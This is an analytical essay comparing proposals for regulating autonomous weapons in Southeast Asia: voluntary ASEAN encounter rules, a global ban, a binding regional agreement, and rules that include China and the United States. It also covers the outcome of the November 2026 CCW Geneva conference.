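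Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023) write in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* that neither the ministers' hotline nor another between ASEAN and Chinese foreign ministries had reportedly played a major role in the many South China Sea incidents since 2016. Those incidents are a fair test of the line to China, but the ministers' hotline connects only ASEAN members, so it has had few chances to help in a crisis.

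In 2018, ASEAN ministers also agreed in principle to follow eleven voluntary UN norms on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure. This shows that ASEAN can adopt voluntary rules on a new technology before there is a treaty. It is much harder to tell whether the norms have changed anyone's behaviour, since states can hide or deny a cyberattack, and rules on autonomous weapons would have the same problem.

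### What shared procedures can still do

A procedure can prevent an honest misreading even if it cannot stop deliberate coercion. The United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals after they signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea. But by 1985 incidents between their navies were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the US navy secretary of the time, whom Odgaard cites in *Reducing Russia-NATO Tensions*. The comparison makes Wyatt's proposal look somewhat stronger than it is, because the 1972 agreement regulated what ships could do, whereas CUES mainly suggests how they should communicate.

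Its success probably came partly from the regular meetings that Anthony and colleagues describe, where senior naval officers worked on safety and left political disputes aside. Britain and Russia revised their agreement in 2021 to adjust safe distances for modern weapons, so such rules can keep up with technology if somebody keeps reviewing them. Indonesia and Malaysia have had an incidents-at-sea agreement since 2001, which gives two of the states Wyatt had in mind some experience to build on.

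Wyatt worried most about accidents between ASEAN members, which mostly have no wish to fight each other. Voluntary rules have a better chance among them than between China and the United States. Even friendly neighbours need such rules, because an autonomous weapon could cause a deadly incident between two governments that wanted no trouble.

Copying the existing guidelines would not be enough for that purpose, though. If a crewed ship ignores a warning that both navies have practised, the other captain has some reason to think the crew is ignoring it deliberately, whereas an autonomous boat may not have recognised the warning. The rules would be far more useful if they required someone with authority over the boat to answer the warning.

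## Voluntary regional rules compared with a treaty or a ban

In proposing rules about answering a warning, Wyatt and Galliott assume that autonomous weapons will be on patrol. Campaigners for a global treaty want to ban at least the fully autonomous ones. Others have called for a binding agreement among ASEAN members, or for incident rules that the United States and China would also follow. The value of Wyatt and Galliott's voluntary rules depends partly on whether any of these alternatives would do more and whether governments would accept it.

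### Wyatt's case for starting with the region

A dominant power can impose rules on a new weapon while its lead over other states is still large. Wyatt thought the United States had this chance with armed drones in the early 2000s, when it could have set norms for their use and secured most of the export market. It did not try until 2015 and 2016, when the technology was already spreading and China and Israel dominated the market. The American effort only partly succeeded, and in Wyatt's view it gave China and Israel more influence over the norms. He doubted that either China or the United States could count on keeping a big enough lead in autonomous weapons to impose its will on Southeast Asia.

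A global institution could write the rules instead, but Wyatt saw little prospect of that while the CCW talks were stalled, so he looked to regional organisations. He wanted ASEAN to build on the work in Geneva, and he described its rules as a way to reduce the short-term risk of escalation while governments negotiated something more complete. In *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*, he and Galliott also sought other ways to address the ethical, moral and legal concerns about these weapons. Procedures for encounters are unlikely to resolve all of those concerns, since a hotline, for example, cannot settle whether a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill.

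Wyatt opposed a pre-emptive ban. He thought it would no longer work because dozens of governments, companies and other groups were already developing the dual-use technology behind the weapons. He also thought it would deprive Southeast Asia of benefits, since autonomous systems could help governments deal with transnational crime, unstable states and poverty at less risk to human life.

The dual-use argument is weaker than it looks, because governments have agreed to ban the use of chlorine as a weapon even though it is a common industrial chemical. A treaty could forbid armed forces to field certain weapons without restricting processors or image-recognition code. Dual-use technology does make compliance hard to check, because a software update could turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. The benefits Wyatt listed are also a weak argument against a narrow ban, because a drone that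 tracks smugglers does not need to be able to fire without a human decision.

### The campaign for a global treaty

In July 2021 Nonviolence International Southeast Asia, a regional peace group, set out what it wanted from a treaty in *Key Elements of the Treaty Banning Fully Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a global coalition, paid for the work, which drew on workshops and meetings with officials, engineers and civil society groups from September 2020 onward.

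The group's main concern is responsibility. In an army or a police force, investigators can trace a decision down the chain of command. This is much harder when a machine has chosen the target, and the group argues that states should prohibit any weapon to which command responsibility cannot apply. It would allow weapons with some autonomy as long as people remain involved at every stage, from launch and target selection to recall. It would ban development as well as use, because criminals or terrorists might otherwise obtain the software. It also wants the treaty to cover components without hampering civilian research, and Wyatt's dual-use objection is strong on this point.

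Nonviolence International Southeast Asia and Wyatt also disagree about who would gain from these weapons. Wyatt expected cheap autonomous weapons to help smaller states resist great powers. The group expects the weapons to be expensive, to divert money that poorer countries need for development, and to leave those countries permanently behind in an arms race. But it warns that many parts are readily available, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that only rich countries will benefit. Wyatt is probably closer to the truth about small drones, while the group is probably closer about large, long-range systems.

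The group's plan also involves ASEAN, whose members would form a caucus to agree on a common position and bring the region's concerns into the treaty talks. The group cites as precedents Southeast Asian support for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and the Bangkok Treaty, which made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Under this plan ASEAN would help write global law, whereas Wyatt wanted it to write its own rules first. The two plans are compatible. If a working group of defence officials agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, a caucus could take it to Geneva.

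### The Geneva conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The best chance was a review conference of the CCW's 128 parties in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations beforehand. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

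Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He publishes with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At the start of the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

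States therefore agreed to draft an instrument by consensus and have until 2028 to do it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they did not commit to binding rules. In a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. Løvold thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, a process in which either can veto any move towards binding rules. The mandate gives diplomats an instrument to draft, which they did not have when Wyatt wrote, but Løvold is right about the veto.

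Wyatt's forecast about Geneva has held up well. Five years after the joint chapter there are still no binding rules, and the new mandate may not produce any. But a treaty does not have to come from the CCW. The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside it, where no single government could block an agreement. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties that way. China, Russia and the United States did not join either of them, and they would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty could influence which weapons Southeast Asian states buy and how they use them, but it would not restrain Chinese craft in disputed waters.

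Both approaches also have little time left. ABC News reports that activists say drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. If they are right, the demonstration point may already have passed before ASEAN could agree on rules.

### A binding agreement within ASEAN

Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, argued in *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, published by the Lowy Institute in 2025, that ASEAN should write its own binding rules. Cambodia and Thailand had recently fought along their border, and their leaders had met face to face to agree on a ceasefire. Ngô fears that autonomous weapons could detect and destroy a target within seconds, leaving no time for anyone to intervene. Ngô also worries that Southeast Asian forces will import most of these weapons, with software and training that reflect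 the seller's ideas about when to use force. Those ideas may be poorly suited to crowded sea lanes and disputed borders.

Ngô's agreement would prohibit weapons that can select and strike human targets without further oversight, but it would not ban autonomy outright. It would require a human veto over any lethal action. Members would notify one another of tests and set up a hotline for incidents. They would also delay the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years while they worked out doctrine and safeguards. The agreement would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so one reluctant government could not hold up the rest. This is an advantage over both the Geneva talks and ASEAN's usual method of consensus.

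The human veto needs more detail. The crew of the USS Jarrett had a veto over their gun in 1991 but did not use it in time. A useful rule would have to guarantee people enough time to decide, or require their approval before the weapon fires. Neighbouring states would also find it hard to check that the veto existed.

Ngô takes the nuclear-weapon-free zone as a model, but that agreement was easier to reach because no Southeast Asian state had nuclear weapons to give up. Some states in the region already own weapons that a rule on autonomy might cover. Mei Ching Liu, a researcher in Singapore, discusses this problem in RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate* (2025). The Geneva experts' working definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target "without intervention by a human user". It could include the Palma guns that protect Vietnamese frigates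 from missiles, and the loitering munitions, or "kamikaze drones", that interest Indonesia and Malaysia. Ngô's prohibition would probably allow the Palma, which usually targets missiles, but it would cover a loitering munition that hunts soldiers by itself.

The same definition could work for Wyatt, who needed one and could not find it in Geneva in 2020. A broad definition causes much more difficulty for a ban than for rules on encounters. A ban might force states to give up weapons they rely on, while the rules would only require a weapon's owner to follow certain procedures when the weapon meets a neighbour's forces.

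### Rules that include China and the United States

CNAS, whose 2024 report on autonomy and stability focuses on China and the United States, favours incident rules that include both countries. An incident between their forces could lead to a far larger war than one between two ASEAN members. Rules that apply only within ASEAN would also not cover a Chinese drone approaching a Philippine ship.

Wyatt left China and the United States out because he expected them to delay the drafting, and events in October 2026 support him. When the ADMM-Plus met in Cebu, in the Philippines, China sent only its embassy's defence attaché. *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting* (Ariffin, 2026) reports that China accused its hosts of obstructing its participation, which they denied. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used his visit to propose a new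 defence framework between the United States and ASEAN, with closer naval coordination (CNA, *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit*, 2026). The ADMM-Plus seems very unlikely to agree on rules for unmanned boats under these conditions.

China and the United States could instead negotiate rules with each other, but dangerous intercepts continued after they did so for military aircraft in 2015. Leaving them out of ASEAN's rules is still a serious drawback, because the rules would not cover the encounters most likely to turn into a major war. ASEAN could write its rules first and then invite outsiders to follow them, as it already does with the air guidelines. China might refuse, but ASEAN members would at least have a shared standard for judging what Chinese craft do.

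### Preventing clashes and keeping people in control

Some of the disagreement arises because these proposals have different aims. A fully autonomous drone that identifies itself, keeps its distance from other aircraft and has a duty officer on call could satisfy every rule on encounters and still be able to choose and kill people by itself in a war. A remotely piloted drone would satisfy the campaigners' treaty, but its pilot could still fly it at a neighbour's warship and cause a crisis. Governments that worry about both dangers need both kinds of rule, and they can work on them at the same time.

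Campaigners may still fear that governments will adopt voluntary rules and then lose interest in binding law. Liu is more hopeful in her RSIS commentary, arguing that a political declaration could shape how states behave and lay the foundation for a binding instrument. ASEAN's experience with cyberspace only partly supports her. According to Fulcrum, ASEAN is the only regional organisation to have endorsed the UN's cyber norms. This shows that regional and global efforts can reinforce each other, but the norms are still voluntary.

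Wyatt presented his rules as a step towards a more complete framework, but he opposed a ban, so that framework would not be the one campaigners want. ASEAN could adopt the rules without opposing a ban. It could state that the rules do not affect any member's position on a treaty, and review them in 2028, when the Geneva talks are due to produce a result.

### What ASEAN and its members have done since 2021

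ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in defence at a meeting in Penang in February 2025. It opens with non-traditional security challenges and praise for existing cooperation. A later report on AI in defence, available from RSIS, treats the statement as a sign that the ministers want to improve their AI capabilities. In July 2025 the foreign ministers welcomed the statement and expressed concern about the "negative consequences and impact of autonomous weapon systems", in a communiqué that Ngô quotes. That put the weapons on ASEAN's agenda, but a shared concern gives a ship's captain no guidance on how to respond to an approaching drone.

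ASEAN does not appear to have adopted guidelines like those Wyatt and Galliott proposed. In May 2026 an opinion article in the Malay Mail (2026) was still urging ASEAN to develop its own principles on military AI through forums such as its defence ministers' meeting. There is also no sign that Wyatt and Galliott's work influenced the 2025 statements.

Most ASEAN members have little say in Geneva. According to Liu's RSIS commentary of December 2025, only four of ASEAN's eleven members (Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore) had joined the CCW. Singapore joined in 2023, after Wyatt finished his thesis. Vietnam had signed the convention but not ratified it, and Indonesia was still outside it. States that have not joined can attend as observers but cannot vote. This is a good argument for a regional route, because the ADMM gives Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam an equal part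 in writing the rules.

The ASEAN members that take part in the Geneva talks have not agreed on what they want. The Philippines supports a binding instrument, but in September 2025 it did not join a Brazilian-led statement calling for negotiations. Liu suggests that its diplomats may have disliked the wording or run out of time to consult their government. Singapore joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a more cautious statement that did not call for negotiations. Thailand, which is only an observer, called for negotiations. An ASEAN caucus would have to reconcile these positions. Rules on encounters might be easier to agree on because governments would not first have to decide whether they want a treaty.

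Thailand made its call during its conflict with Cambodia, in which armed drones caused some of the damage. Wyatt worried about accidents between neighbours that did not want to fight, but Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, fought deliberately. The air and maritime guidelines could not have helped much, since they apply only on or over the high seas and the fighting was along a land border. New rules modelled closely on them would not cover fighting on land either.

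Singapore took over as chair of the defence ministers' meetings on 29 October 2026 and will lead them in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). It would be a natural sponsor for rules on unmanned craft. It has a vote in Geneva, and Liu reports that Austria and other states have praised its contributions there as pragmatic. Singapore also held the chair in 2018, when the ministers adopted the air guidelines, which Wyatt traced to a concept paper from the previous year, under the Philippines. To match that pace, Singapore would need a draft on unmanned craft early in 2027.
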